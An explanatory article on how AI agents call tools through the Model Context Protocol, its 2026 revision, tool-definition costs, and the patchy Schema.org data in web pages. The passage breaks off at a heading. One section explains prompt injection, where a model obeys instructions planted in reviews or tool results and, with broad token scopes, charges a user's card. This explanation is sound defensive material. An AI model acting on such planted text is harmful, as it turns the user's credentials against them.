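# Tool protocols and machine-readable web data for AI agents, and their security

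## How language models came to use software

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can write out the steps for booking a restaurant table, but it cannot book one because it has no connection to the restaurant. Developers therefore add ordinary software that reads the model's output, carries out the actions it specifies, and returns the results to the model as text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with this kind of software.

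Some AI agents use other programs through web pages designed for people. Others use interfaces designed for programs. Since November 2024, many of these interfaces have used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications discover and call functions in other programs and read data from them. The choice of interface affects how reliably an agent completes a task. It also affects security, because every interface exposes the agent to outside text and gives it new permissions.

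### From text to action

*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations, and the model determines when and how to call them, but "the model never runs anything on its own."

Each such operation is a tool, meaning a named function that a program offers to a model. The model learns about it from a tool definition, which consists of the function's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Friday at half past seven. The application sends the model this message together with the definition of a tool named `book_table`. The model then writes something like this:

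```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "book_table",
  "input": {
    "restaurant": "Trattoria Lucia",
    "date": "2026-12-04",
    "time": "19:30",
    "party_size": 4
  }
}
```

To make the booking, the application has to recognise this text as a request, extract the tool name and inputs, and run the matching function. The function contacts the booking system and gets an answer, such as a confirmation number or a notice that 19:30 is full. The application puts that answer into a tool result, which carries the same id as the request so that the model can match the two, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The application then calls the model again with the original messages, the model's request and the result. If 19:30 was full, the model may write a second request for 20:00 or ask the user. The loop normally ends when the model answers without making another request.

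A model's context is all the text it reads when producing its next output, including the instructions, tool definitions and tool results. In this loop, the application resends the whole conversation on every round, so the context grows with each call. Anthropic points out that the model receives only a tool's schema and result, not the code behind it, so the model largely has to rely on the tool's description being accurate.

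### One booking by three routes

An agent with only a browser can still make the booking, and the restaurant does not have to cooperate. The application sends the model a screenshot of the restaurant's site, or the page's HTML (the code from which a browser draws the page), and the model responds with a small action, such as clicking at some position or typing a few words. After each action, it gets a fresh view of the page. It has to find the date picker, dismiss the cookie notice, and spot that the form has reset the party size to two without warning. It may take a dozen rounds to get a confirmation. Some pages make this easier with structured data, which gives facts such as opening hours in a fixed machine-readable form beside the visible text.

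If the booking company has an API, the agent can book without using the web page. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, in a format its developers specify. A programmer on the AI application reads the company's documentation, then writes a function that sends the booking as a single request and a tool definition for that function. The model can now call `book_table`, as in the example above, and one round may be enough. But the function is custom code that connects this application to this company, and somebody has to repair it when the company changes its API.

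With a shared protocol such as MCP, the booking company writes the function and the tool definition itself and offers them through a program called a server. The application connects to the server, receives the list of tools in a standard form, and passes the definitions to the model, so its developers don't need to know that the booking company exists.

The model's request can be identical over the API and over MCP. With custom code, the application's developer usually writes the tool definition that the model reads and runs the code behind it, but with MCP a third party may do both.

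These routes overlap, since Anthropic gives its models control of a desktop or browser through tools with published schemas, and a click on a web page passes through the same loop as a call to `book_table`. Whichever route an agent takes, it needs some way to prove that it may act for the user. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the example of a user's files on Google Drive. ChatGPT can reach them only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code execution tool with API tokens.

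### The integration problem

If ten AI applications need to work with fifty services, custom code requires a separate connector for every pair, up to 10 × 50 = 500. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this the M × N integration problem in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security. A common standard reduces the work from the product of the two numbers to roughly their sum.

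The saving depends on having many applications and many services. Connecting one application to fifty services takes 50 custom connectors or 51 implementations of the protocol, so the protocol saves no work. Adding an eleventh application, however, would take up to fifty new custom connectors but only one new implementation of the protocol.

Both totals are idealised. Few applications need every service, so 500 is a maximum. The figure of 60 holds only if any two implementations of the protocol work together, and implementations are updated at different speeds. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that many client programs still relied on a deprecated method of sending messages, while adoption of its replacement was 27.9%.

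Someone still has to write custom code to connect an MCP server to an existing API. Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 official MCP servers and found that 89% relied fully or partly on an existing web API, according to *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026). Of the tools on these servers, 92% were simple wrappers around API calls, and they exposed a median of only 19% of the available operations. An MCP server is therefore very often a standard interface to part of an existing API. The advantage is that one party writes the connecting code once and every application can use it.

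### From plug-ins to a shared protocol

Language models called software in research before they did so in most products. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) answered questions by writing browser commands as text, and Meta's Toolformer (2023) learned to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs into the text it was producing. Gaire and colleagues distinguish three phases in products. At first, developers wrote the retrieval code for each data source directly into each application. Vendors such as OpenAI then introduced plug-in systems, which standardised tool definitions but tied developers to one company's models. The third phase began with MCP, an open standard usable with any model.

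According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), David Soria Parra proposed the open protocol that became MCP to his Anthropic colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the two spent the next few months building it. Anthropic released it on 25 November. In the launch statement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. The release included ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems. One of these controlled a web browser through a program called Puppeteer, so models could also use websites' on-screen interfaces through MCP from the first day.

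*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Willison's (2024) blog note from launch day, described MCP servers as processes that the Claude desktop app started on the user's own computer. Support for remote servers followed in March 2025. Soria Parra said in a September 2026 talk that the models of late 2024 could manage little more than demonstrations with MCP. According to @IT's Japanese trade-press report of the talk, *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, he credited coding agents with the first serious use, because compilers and automated tests could catch a model's mistakes and guide it in correcting them.

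Competitors adopted MCP while it was still Anthropic's own project. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). On 9 December, Anthropic announced the protocol's transfer to the new foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The transfer did not change the project's governance model. The maintainers are still in charge of the specification, and Soria Parra, an Anthropic employee, is still a lead maintainer. By October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations.

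### What the usage figures count

The usual measure of MCP's adoption is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build MCP servers and clients. In December 2025, Anthropic reported more than 97 million downloads a month for the Python and TypeScript kits. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) claimed over 400 million a month. Soria Parra and Delimarsky give the newest figure, more than 700 million in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, compared with just over 90 million a year earlier. Their count also includes the C#, Rust and Ruby kits, so it is not exactly comparable with the December figure, but the extra languages are no reason to doubt that growth was very fast.

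Download counts do not measure users or tool calls, though. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript and TypeScript packages, counts every package file it successfully delivers. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, that includes deliveries to automated build servers, mirrors, and robots that fetch every package for analysis. A company whose test system reinstalls its packages after each code change can add thousands of downloads without gaining a user. The counts also miss some use. Stein, who used downloads of the servers themselves as a rough proxy for use, notes that cached copies and private mirrors are not counted. Nor are servers that run remotely, which a person can add to a chat application without downloading anything. Stein concludes that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

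Counts of MCP projects can also be misleading. Chidambaram and colleagues found 148,919 distinct GitHub repositories that matched MCP search terms, and kept 33,319 after filtering out empty, inactive and apparently experimental ones. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that more than half of its 8,401 valid projects were abandoned or of low value.

Tool calls would be better evidence, since a call means that an agent did something, but the public has to rely on the companies that hold the logs. @IT reports more than 1.2 billion calls a month through Claude in the first quarter of 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, but does not state the January level. These figures leave little doubt that agents now use MCP on a large scale.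 They do not give the number of people or completed tasks, and one request can set off several calls. Preparing for a meeting, for example, may involve the calendar, recent messages, email and a shared drive.

### Text without boundaries, and borrowed authority

A language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as one stream of text. Applications label the parts, and training makes the model tend to respect the labels, but nothing in the model strictly prevents it from obeying a sentence in a tool result. A conventional program that fetches a restaurant's reviews will store or display them, while a model that reads the same reviews may follow a line addressed to AI assistants. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Gaire and colleagues observe that many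 MCP implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation. How much harm an injection does depends on the tools available, because, as Stein notes, an agent can act on a malicious instruction only when it has tools to act with. In Stein's data, tools that change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, measured by downloads.

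A program acts with the authority of the credentials it holds. The booking company's server does not receive the reason for a request, so it checks the credential that came with it. This is often an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act at a service on someone's behalf. The token carries named permissions called scopes. One might allow the program to read reservations, another to make them, and another to charge the card on file. The service cannot distinguish a request the user wanted from one that rests on the model's misreading or one that an attacker planted in a review, so it will carry out any of them that the scopes allow. If an application obtained all three permissions to book one dinner, an injected instruction can cause a charge to the card. An agent that works with many services may hold many tokens, and Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, stresses that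 MCP clients must keep each credential tied to the authorization server that issued it.

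## How the Model Context Protocol exposes tools to a model

MCP divides the work of a tool call among a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it can run on the user's computer or in a data centre. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and that client holds the connection to the server. The language model never handles MCP messages, because the host translates between the model's text and the protocol.

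Only the host has the whole conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, sets out the design principle that servers should not be able to read the full conversation or see into one another. A shop's server therefore receives little more than the arguments of a call. This protection depends on what the model puts in those arguments, because they leave the host. If a user has pasted a medical letter into the chat and the model copies a line of it into a product search, the shop receives that line.

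The messages below follow the specification of 28 July 2026, which its maintainers call 2026-07-28.

### Local and remote connections

The client and server exchange messages in a format called JSON-RPC. A request has a method name, parameters and an id, and the response repeats the id. MCP defines two standard transports, or ways of carrying these messages.

The local transport is stdio. The client starts the server as a program on the same computer, writes requests to its standard input and reads answers from its standard output. These are text channels that the operating system gives every process. Each message is one line. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, if the program crashes, the client should restart it and can resend the lost requests.

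Remote servers use Streamable HTTP, which uses the same kind of requests that browsers send to websites. The client sends each message as a separate POST request to the server's single address. The server answers with one JSON object or with a stream, which can include progress notices before the final result. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* also requires the client to copy the method and the tool name into the HTTP headers, so that a company's gateway can route or block a call without parsing its body. Servers that process the body must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise, a client could get past a gateway by naming a harmless search tool in the header and a deletion tool in the body.

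### One exchange, from list to result

Suppose a coffee shop runs a remote MCP server, and a user tells an AI application to put two bags of the house espresso in a basket. The client may first send `server/discover`, to which the server replies with the protocol versions and features it supports. This step is optional. The client can send `tools/list` straight away, and the server answers with its tool definitions, shortened here to two:

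```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "create_basket",
        "description": "Open an empty basket. Baskets expire after 24 hours.",
        "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false }
      },
      {
        "name": "add_item",
        "description": "Put a product in an open basket.",
        "inputSchema": {
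          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "basket_id": { "type": "string" },
            "sku": { "type": "string", "description": "Product code" },
            "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
          },
          "required": ["basket_id", "sku"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The `required` list in a schema marks the inputs that every call must include. Besides the name, description and input schema, a tool definition can have a `title` and `icons` for display to the user, an `outputSchema` that defines the structure of the result, and `annotations` that describe the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

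Tool names have to be unique only within one server. A user who connects two shops may have two tools called `add_item`, and the host then needs a way to distinguish them, such as a prefix. The Model Context Protocol specification's chapter on tools warns against using the server's self-declared name for this, because two servers may have the same name.

The host collects the definitions from all connected servers and places them in the model's context along with the user's message. MCP does not regulate how the model chooses a tool, which depends on the model and on how the host presents the definitions. In this example, the model already has the product code from a search tool. It needs to call `add_item` but doesn't have the required `basket_id`. No field in the protocol states that `create_basket` must come first, so the model has to work that out from the names and descriptions before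 it requests `create_basket`.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, so the host may ask the user at this point. The client then sends the request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_basket

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
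  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_basket",
    "arguments": {},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "example-app", "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The model produced only the tool name and the empty arguments. The client added the rest, including the `_meta` block with the protocol version, the client's identity and its capabilities. The capability `elicitation` means that this client can put a question from the server to the user. The server creates the basket and replies:

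```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"basket_id\": \"bsk_7f3k9q\"}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "basket_id": "bsk_7f3k9q" }
  }
}
```

The id appears twice because older clients read only the text in `content`, while newer ones can take the typed value from `structuredContent`. The host puts the result into the context and calls the model again. The model copies the id into its next request, which the client sends with these parameters and the same `_meta` block as before:

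```json
{
  "name": "add_item",
  "arguments": {
    "basket_id": "bsk_7f3k9q",
    "sku": "espresso-250g",
    "quantity": 2
  }
}
```

The server looks up the basket by that id, adds the coffee and returns a confirmation. The host places the confirmation in the model's context, so the model can tell the user that the bags are in the basket.

If the basket had expired, the server would have returned a result marked `"isError": true` with a sentence saying so. Clients should pass such errors on to the model, which can then create a new basket. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a JSON-RPC error instead. Clients may pass that on too, but according to the specification, the model is less likely to recover from it because the fault is in the form of the request.

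### Tools, resources and prompts

Besides tools, a server can offer resources and prompts. A resource is a piece of data with its own address, such as a file, a database schema or a month of calendar entries. A prompt is a message template with blanks to fill in. The three differ mainly in who starts their use. The model chooses tools, the application selects resources, and the user invokes prompts, according to the Model Context Protocol project's guide to servers.

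In the guide's example, a user planning a holiday picks a "Plan a vacation" prompt, perhaps by typing a slash command, and fills in the cities, dates and budget. The application reads the user's calendar and travel preferences as resources and gives them to the model, which then uses tools to search for flights and hotels. A developer could instead have written a tool that fetches the same calendar entries. The model would then decide whether to fetch them, whereas the application can load a resource before the model starts.

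However, all of this material ends up in the same context. In the example, the travel server's prompt leads the model to call a tool on a separate weather server. So although the servers' connections are kept separate, text from one server can affect what the model does with another.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Under the previous specification, 2025-11-25, the exchange above would have started with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` request with its version and capabilities, and a remote server could answer with a session id that the client had to include in every later request. Model Context Protocol (2025) listed "Stateful connections" among the protocol's basic features.

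That arrangement suited a local program with one user. A busy remote service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests among them. If one copy holds a session, another can't continue it, so the operator has to send each client back to the same copy every time or make all copies share a store of sessions. The Model Context Protocol team's post on the release candidate gives this as the reason for removing both the handshake and the session. Since every request now includes its own version and capabilities, any copy can answer it. Each request repeats some information, but this adds very little overhead compared with a call to a language model, and the model doesn't need to read the extra lines.

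| | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of contact | `initialize` handshake | Any request; `server/discover` is optional |
| Client's version and capabilities | Exchanged at the handshake | Included in every request |
| State between calls | Protocol session, with an `Mcp-Session-Id` over HTTP | Handles such as `basket_id`, passed as arguments |
| Server needs an answer | Server sends its own request to the client | Server returns `input_required`; client repeats the call |
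| Tool list | Could vary by connection | Same on every connection, with a stated lifetime |
| Long-running work | Experimental part of the core | Tasks extension |
| Standard transports | stdio and Streamable HTTP | stdio and Streamable HTTP |

The shop still has to remember what is in the basket. It could previously tie the basket to the session, hidden from the model, but now it gives the model a handle, the `basket_id`. In the release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team claims that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can pass them between tools. The announcement contains no measurements, but the argument is plausible because a model comparing two possible orders can open two baskets and keep them separate, which is awkward when each session has a single implicit basket.

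Handles have drawbacks too. The model has to copy the string exactly, and a host that shortens a long conversation might drop it. Anyone who obtains the string may try to use it. The specification therefore tells servers with user accounts to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. On a server without accounts, the string is the only protection, so it has to be hard to guess and should expire.

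#### When the server needs an answer

Suppose the user now asks to check out, and the shop wants confirmation of the price. Before the revision, the server sent its own request to the client while the original call was still open. Now it ends its turn with an incomplete result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_order": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
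      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Order 2 items for 18.40 euros?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "eyJ0b3RhbCI6MTguNDB9..."
}
```

The client shows the question to the user, then repeats the original call under a new id with the answer attached. It also sends back `requestState`, a string in which the server can store whatever it needs to continue. A different copy of the server can therefore finish the order. Roth and McCaffrey (2026), who proposed this change in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, expected it to make servers significantly cheaper to run. The change also makes the feature available to services that had avoided sessions. Supabase, a database company, ran its MCP server without sessions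 and found confirmations hard to add. Its head of product now plans to ask users before a tool creates a project that costs money or runs a query that deletes data.

Because `requestState` passes through the client, a malicious client could alter it, for example by changing a price. The *Multi Round-Trip Requests* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to treat the string as attacker-controlled. If the string affects permissions or business logic, the server must add a cryptographic check and reject any string that fails it. The chapter also recommends making the string expire quickly and tying it to the particular user and request. Even then, a client could send a valid string twice, so a server that redeems gift vouchers must keep its own record of used vouchers, even though the protocol is stateless.

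A similar problem arises when a connection breaks. Under the revision, clients can no longer resume an interrupted HTTP stream. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client must send the request again under a new id. The server has to treat the broken stream as a cancellation, but by then it may have placed the order. Unless the shop recognises the second request as a repeat, the customer could pay twice. A `basket_id` helps because the server can check whether it has already sold that basket's contents.

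#### Lists with a lifetime

In the tool list above, `ttlMs` is 300,000 milliseconds, so the client may treat the list as fresh for five minutes. `cacheScope` is `public`, so shared caches may also store the list for other users. To detect changes sooner, a client can open a `subscriptions/listen` stream, on which the server announces new or altered tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns in its architecture overview that these notices may not arrive, so clients should also fetch the list again periodically.

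The tool list can no longer depend on the connection or on earlier calls, but it can still depend on the caller's permissions. The shop may therefore hide its refund tool from customers whose credentials don't allow refunds. The specification also recommends listing tools in a stable order, because many model providers can reuse computation when a context begins with the same text as an earlier one. Reordering the tools would change that text and limit the reuse.

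#### Extensions, and the slow end of old versions

The revision gave optional features, called extensions, a formal framework in which they can develop separately from the core specification. One extension, MCP Apps, lets a server supply a small interactive page, such as a seat map, that appears inside the conversation. The host runs the page in a sandboxed frame, isolated from the rest of the application. Servers declare their page templates in advance so the host can inspect them before running them. A click that triggers a tool goes through the same consent and logging as a request from the model.

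The other new official extension, Tasks, handles work that takes too long for one request. The server answers `tools/call` with a handle for the task, and the client checks the task's status until the result is ready. The client can also supply further input or cancel the task. An earlier version let clients list all tasks, but the maintainers removed this because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to show each client only its own tasks.

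In July, the maintainers deprecated some older features, including sampling, which lets a server use the host's language model to generate text. These features will keep working for at least twelve months, and the maintainers' new policy sets the same minimum for future removals.

Old and new versions will probably coexist for much longer than that, since many clients were slow to adopt MCP's previous change of transport. On release day, four software development kits supported the new specification, but Anthropic was still rolling out support across its own Claude products. A client that handles both versions can send `server/discover` to a local server and fall back to the old handshake if it gets no recognisable answer.

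### What tool definitions cost

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word and have nothing to do with access tokens. Every tool definition in the context takes up some of them. Assume that a user connects five servers with 20 tools each, and that a definition averages 300 tokens:

5 × 20 × 300 = 30,000 tokens

The model reads these tool definitions before it does any work. At 30,000 tokens, they fill 15% of a 200,000-token context window, or 3% of a one-million-token window. Over a task with ten rounds, the model processes 300,000 tokens of definitions. Reusing earlier computation makes the repeats cheaper, but the definitions still take up the same space in the context. Caching the `tools/list` response saves even less, because it only spares the client a network request.

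Three hundred tokens per tool may be a low estimate. In *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic described a setup of five servers with 58 tools whose definitions took about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool. At that rate, the hundred tools above would need about 95,000 tokens.

Models also choose worse when they have many tools. *LongFuncEval* (Kate et al., 2025) tested models with growing numbers of tools and found that performance fell by 7% to 85%, depending on the model and setting. That range is too wide to suggest a general limit on the number of tools. The decline is unsurprising, since a set of a hundred tools is likely to include several with similar names and overlapping descriptions.

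One remedy is to search for tools before loading them. *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) stores tool descriptions in an external index, retrieves the most relevant ones for each request, and gives only those to the model. This raised selection accuracy from 13.62% to 43.13% and cut the length of the prompt by more than half, though the model still chose wrongly in most cases.

Anthropic's version gives the model a search tool and keeps the other tool definitions out of the context until the model searches for them. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose with search from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5. Independent results would be stronger evidence, since Anthropic sells the feature. Both models date from 2025, and Opus 4.5 did much better than Opus 4 even without search, so newer models may gain less accuracy from it,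 though they would still save context space.

Hosts can also load definitions in stages. The Model Context Protocol overview calls this progressive tool discovery and recommends it to clients with many servers. The model might first see a short list of tool names, then request the full definitions of the two or three it needs. This adds an extra round, and the model may never find a tool with a vague name or description. For a user with only six tools, loading everything is simpler.

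A third approach reduces the tokens used by tool results as well as definitions. Ordinarily, each tool result passes through the model's context, even when it is only needed as input to another tool. If the model instead writes a short program that calls the tools, the program can pass data between them directly. For example, to find the ten largest of 5,000 orders, the program can fetch and sort them all and return only ten lines. Anthropic reported that this method lowered average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%. Because the host runs code written by a model, it needs an isolated environment and limits on what the code can access.

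### OpenAPI and Agent2Agent

Machine-readable descriptions of what a program can do existed before MCP. Many companies publish an OpenAPI description of their web API, a file that lists each address, its operations, their parameters and the format of the responses. A developer can automatically convert each operation into a tool. This has become easier because MCP's July revision allows the full JSON Schema vocabulary for tool inputs, including alternatives and references, and recent versions of OpenAPI use the same vocabulary.

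OpenAPI only describes an interface, however. The application still has to format its requests for each API and handle that API's particular errors. MCP uses the same form of call and result for every server, and it lets a server ask the user a question during a call. A developer who connects one application to one well-documented API may need only the OpenAPI file. Converting a large API automatically can produce a poor tool set for a model. At 300 tokens each, 400 operations would take 120,000 tokens, and many of them would be steps that make sense only in combination. A well-designed MCP server may therefore leave out most of an API.

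Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents with other agents. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills. Another agent can then send it a task as a message, follow the task's status, answer questions and receive the finished output. The receiving agent does not have to reveal its model, tools or working methods. Unlike an MCP client, which calls a particular function with arguments that fit a schema, an Agent2Agent client sends a goal and lets the receiving agent decide how to achieve it.

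Agent2Agent and MCP can work together. A travel agent might use Agent2Agent to ask an airline's agent to rebook a passenger, and the airline's agent might use MCP to query its seat database. The distinction between the protocols is less clear than it used to be, because an MCP tool can look much like another agent to the client. The server can have a language model behind the tool, and the Tasks extension lets the tool work for hours and request further input.

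## Structured data in web pages and why it is inconsistent

A company has to build and run an MCP server before an agent can use it. Many shops and restaurants have only a website, so an agent that needs a price or an opening time has to get it from a web page. Its chances of getting the right answer depend partly on what the page contains besides the visible text.

### What a program finds in a page

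A browser receives a page as HTML, in which tags mark the headings, paragraphs, links, images and forms. The tags describe the page's structure but little of its meaning. For example, a shop's page for headphones may contain `<span class="p1">199,00</span>`, where nothing identifies the number as a price. A person recognises the price from the layout, and a language model can often recognise it from the surrounding words, though it may first have to read a lot of code for menus and styling.

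The browser also uses the HTML to build an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page for screen readers and other assistive software. Each entry has a role, such as button or link, and usually a name. Part of the tree for the headphones page might look like this:

```
heading "Norvik H5 Headphones Black"
text "199,00"
combobox "Quantity" value "1"
button "Add to basket"
```

The tree is usually much shorter than the HTML and lists the controls, so it suits agents as well. But its quality depends on the site's code. If a developer builds the basket button from a generic box that reacts to clicks, the tree may contain no button. Image names come from alternative text that the site has to supply. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), a chapter of its yearly Web Almanac, found that 15% of the images on the median mobile page had blank alternative text. Blank text is correct for a decorative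 line, but it's a problem if a discount appears only in a picture.

Structured data gives the facts explicitly. Most sites that publish it use the vocabulary of Schema.org, which defines types such as `Product` and `Offer` and properties such as `price`. They can write it in three formats. JSON-LD puts the facts in a separate block that the browser does not display:

```html
<script type="application/ld+json">
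{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "Offer",
  "price": "199.00",
  "priceCurrency": "EUR"
}
</script>
```

Microdata adds attributes to the visible parts of the page:

```html
<div itemscope itemtype="https://schema.org/Offer">
  <span itemprop="price" content="199.00">199,00</span>
  <meta itemprop="priceCurrency" content="EUR">
</div>
```

Here shoppers see "199,00" and programs read 199.00 from the `content` attribute. RDFa works in much the same way with different attribute names.

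JSON-LD is easier to add because a template can insert the whole block without changing the layout. However, the page then contains the price twice, and an update may change only one copy.

An agent doesn't necessarily receive a page's structured data. JSON-LD blocks don't appear in screenshots or the accessibility tree, so the AI application has to extract them from the HTML and put them in the model's context.

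### Schema.org and its adoption

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org in June 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined that November, according to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026). Its common vocabulary let a site owner mark up a page once for all four companies.

About half of web pages now have some structured data. HTTP Archive found it on 50% of home pages in 2025, slightly more than a year earlier. Brinkmann (2025) reported a similar share for Web Data Commons, which extracts markup from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the October 2024 crawl, 51.25% of 2.4 billion pages had structured data, and these pages came from 16.5 million of the 37.4 million websites (44%).

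JSON-LD is the leading format for Schema.org data. HTTP Archive found it on 43% of home pages. On inner pages, such as those for single products, it found JSON-LD on 37% to 39% and Microdata on 19%. For the 2023 crawl, Brinkmann counted about 9.5 million websites with JSON-LD, 7.4 million with Microdata and half a million with RDFa. Because 15 million sites had any structured data, many must use more than one format. An agent that reads only JSON-LD would find no structured data on about 5.5 million of the 15 million.

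Search Engine Journal's summary of the 2024 edition of HTTP Archive's *Structured data* seems to contradict this ranking, with RDFa at 66% and JSON-LD at 41%. The likely explanation is Open Graph, a set of tags that control how a link looks when shared on social media. Open Graph tags use an attribute from RDFa, and 64% of sites had them. They usually contain a title, a picture and a short description, which are little help in comparing two offers.

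Google's own counts of individual terms became public in June 2026. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) introduced monthly figures, drawn from Google's crawl, for the number of domains that use each type and property. The dataset gives ranges because exact counts fluctuate from day to day and could reveal changes on particular sites. PPC Land's analysis of the first release produces this distribution:

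| Domains using the type | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 12 | `WebSite`, `BreadcrumbList`, `Organization`, `SearchAction` |
| 1 million to 10 million | 35 | `Product`, `Offer`, `Review`, `Article`, `FAQPage` |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 39 | `NewsArticle`, `HowTo`, `MerchantReturnPolicy` |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 151 | `Hospital`, `PodcastEpisode`, `Legislation` |
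| 1,000 to 10,000 | 236 | `ClaimReview`, `DataCatalog` |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 485 | `PodcastSeason`, `CorrectionComment` |

Half of the 958 types appear on fewer than 1,000 domains, as do 82% of the 4,587 properties. Low use doesn't necessarily mean these terms have failed, because some are new and others serve small fields such as medicine. Many of the most common types describe the website itself. `BreadcrumbList`, for instance, describes the trail of links that shows a page's place in the site.

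These counts overstate how much data an agent will find. According to Schema.org's *About Usage Statistics*, a domain counts once for each term it uses, whether the term appears on one page or a hundred. A shop that marks up one product out of ten thousand therefore counts as a user of `Product`.

### Two shops, one pair of headphones

Suppose a user in Germany asks an agent to find the cheaper of two offers for black Norvik H5 headphones, provided that the shop has them in stock. Shop A's page contains this JSON-LD:

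```json
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Norvik H5",
  "color": "Black",
  "gtin13": "0012345678905",
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": 209.00,
    "priceCurrency": "EUR",
    "availability": "https://schema.org/InStock"
  }
}
```

Shop B's page has less:

```json
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Norvik H5 Headphones Black",
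  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": "199,00"
  }
}
```

The agent has to establish that both shops sell the same product. Shop A gives a GTIN, the number printed under a product's barcode, but shop B doesn't, so the agent has to compare names. "Norvik H5" could also be last year's version or a refurbished pair. If the agent's software filters offers by the `color` property, it drops shop B's offer, which has the word "Black" only in the name.

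Next, the agent has to read the price. Schema.org's rules, given on its *BuyAction* page among others, require a full stop as the decimal mark and advise against using commas to group digits. They also allow a price to be either a number or text, so "199,00" has a permitted data type but breaks the formatting rule. A language model will probably read it as 199. An ordinary program that strips commas as thousands separators will get 19,900 and rank shop B as far more expensive. The program reports no error, and the agent sends the user to shop A.

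Even if the agent reads the number correctly, it has to guess the currency from clues such as the site's language and web address. If shop B is Swiss and charges in francs, the headphones cost about 215 euros at an assumed rate of 1.08 euros to the franc, and shop A is cheaper. If shop B charges in euros, it is cheaper by ten euros.

Shop B's markup also omits availability, so an agent cannot tell from it whether the headphones are in stock. An agent that guesses may send the user to a sold-out product or reject the better offer.

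The agent can fill these gaps by opening shop B's page and reading the visible text, but this takes extra rounds that complete and current markup would have made unnecessary. The page might show "€199, back in three weeks", which answers both questions. Or it might show €219 because a sale has ended, while the markup still has the sale price. The agent could then put the headphones in the basket and check the total.

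### How common the gaps are

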